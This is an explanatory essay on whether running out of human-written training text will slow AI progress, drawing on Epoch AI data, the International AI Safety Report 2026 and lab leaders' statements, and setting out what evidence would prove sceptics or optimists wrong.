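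The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data. A 125-fold increase over Grok 4's training compute would be about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, just past the point at which a conventional model would use up the effective stock of text. The report says experts disagree about whether scarce high-quality data will force developers to change their methods. It describes anything from a plateau in progress to rapid acceleration as plausible.

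Neither report predicts when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI defines it as AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, and explains that scaling trends can't show when that will happen. Forecasters can extend a trend only for tasks where systems have begun to improve, and nobody knows whether existing tests include the tasks that AI will find hardest. Epoch AI gave proving a substantial new theorem unaided as an example of a task with little progress. OpenAI released its manuscripts just over a year later, so a lack of progress on a task can also be a poor guide to how soon AI will do it.

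### What the record since 2024 shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

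OpenAI scaled back pretraining over part of this period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

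This is good evidence that abilities can grow without more pretraining. It's weaker evidence about a shortage of text. OpenAI might have changed course because reinforcement learning offered more improvement for the money, or because good new text had become so hard to find that a bigger pretraining run was no longer worth it.

A shortage of text probably didn't force the change. By the 20-to-1 rule, a training run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, and the web has roughly 100 trillion usable ones. Using five times as many tokens per parameter would raise the requirement to about 130 trillion, which a developer could cover by repeating some of the text. But the best text may well have been scarce. If the last 30 trillion tokens were mostly product pages and idle chat, they would have done little to improve GPT-4.5's programming, while practice on problems with automatic tests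 could improve it a lot.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* favours the first explanation, that OpenAI was concentrating on post-training. It also notes that the comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company was hardly short of chips. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But in September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest known run, so there is no public confirmation that GPT-6 Astra used more than GPT-4.5.

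Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It doesn't seem to have reversed. Will Depue's rough estimate for 2026 was that the whole industry spends $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, less than OpenAI alone was expected to spend on research compute in 2025. Lower spending on data doesn't rule out a shortage, though, because laboratories can't buy text that doesn't exist.

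None of this shows how fast progress would have been with unlimited text. To find out, a laboratory would have to pretrain two large models, one with plenty of fresh text and one without, and then give them identical post-training. No frontier laboratory has published such a comparison.

Statements from laboratories since late 2025 don't fill the gap. Ilya Sutskever's view that the field must return to research implies that he expects little more from pretraining in its current form. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that he still thinks the amount, quality and distribution of data matter. But his remark about the technology doesn't separate pretraining from other sources of progress.

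His doubts may have changed, though. In July 2025 he gave a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within the next two years, according to The Singju Post's transcript. That period runs until mid-2027, and the index has risen by 17 points since GPT-5. In the February 2026 interview, according to the blog gu-log (2026), he was 90% confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He assigned 5% to disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan and 5% to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results nobody can verify. The blog's summary doesn't mention a lack of data among these risks.

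### Where a shortage would bite first

Some areas have always been short of data, so they give an idea of what happens when text can't be scaled up. Running out of English web pages wouldn't reduce the data these areas have, but it would end one source of improvement for them, since much of what a model learns from a larger general collection carries over.

Smaller languages provide the best measurements of how a shortage of text affects models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation across 83 languages, in which models did substantially worse in languages with little digital text. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% about Ethiopian culture. Models also recall facts about poorer countries less well. Lack of text is the obvious explanation but may not be the only one. The 83-language evaluation also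 found worse results for non-Latin scripts, including some used for languages with plenty of text. Developers also have fewer good tests for finding and fixing mistakes outside English.

There is less evidence about specialist knowledge. Epoch AI notes that models are worse at programming languages with less public code, presumably because they had less of it to train on. Programs in any language can be tested automatically, so a lack of checks can't easily explain the difference. Sometimes specialist data has no substitute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. A model that can search for documents needs less specialist text in its training set, but searching doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has written down. Nobody has measured how much the lack of that knowledge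 limits models, since a test would first require somebody to record it.

Robots lack a different kind of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but they do badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. More text would probably not fix this. Amodei argued in 2023 that robotics follows the same scaling patterns as language where data exists, which would mean that the shortage could be addressed by collecting more data (Patel). Physical skill isn't part of general AI if the term covers only intellectual tasks, but the shortage would be much more serious under a definition that includes any human job.

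In fields without automatic checks, such as law and management, the performance of reasoning methods is mostly uncertain rather than known to be poor. Most evidence that these methods work comes from mathematics and programming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it unclear how far the gains will spread to fields where data is limited and performance is hard to assess. Law and management have plenty of text about them but may lack an easy substitute for it, because a model can't repeatedly test whether a reorganisation made a company better, the way it can practise a proof a million times.

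### What would prove each side wrong

The sceptics' strongest argument is that progress has been fast for temporary reasons. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that funding can't keep growing this fast after about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Natural text will run out at around the same time, and reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that pretraining has created. If so, growth in chips, the supply of new text and the easy gains from reinforcement learning would all dwindle within a few years of each other. The essay estimates that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050.

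This argument would fail if reinforcement learning kept adding abilities to a model whose pretraining stayed fixed. A clear example would be a model that learned a kind of task the original model couldn't do in any number of attempts, preferably one that can't be checked automatically. The argument would also fail if AI abilities kept rising at about the present rate through the early 2030s while both human text and compute grew slowly.

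Optimists rely partly on experience. Critics have repeatedly said that models were reaching a limit, and Amodei told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that each time developers had found a way around it or scaling had got past it. He admitted that only induction supports expecting this to continue. In the same interview, as Willison (2024) quotes from a Bloomberg report, he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain. Experience alone is a weak argument, because a trend can hold for a long time and then end. The optimists' stronger argument is that a shortage of text would arrive gradually and that no single replacement has to make up for all of it. Repeating text, rewriting it, training on video and practising on problems with checkable answers could each supply part of what is missing.

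They would be wrong if a developer increased its training compute tenfold, used all these replacements, and got a model that was hardly better. They would also be wrong, though less badly, if average scores kept climbing but models stayed about as far behind as they are now in Ethiopian culture, rare specialisms and work that can't be checked. The models' abilities would then be growing without becoming much more general.

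A flat Capabilities Index wouldn't be enough to show that a shortage of text had slowed progress, because a fall in investment or a lack of electricity could flatten it too. We would also need to see that compute had kept growing and that progress had slowed most in the abilities that depend on human writing.
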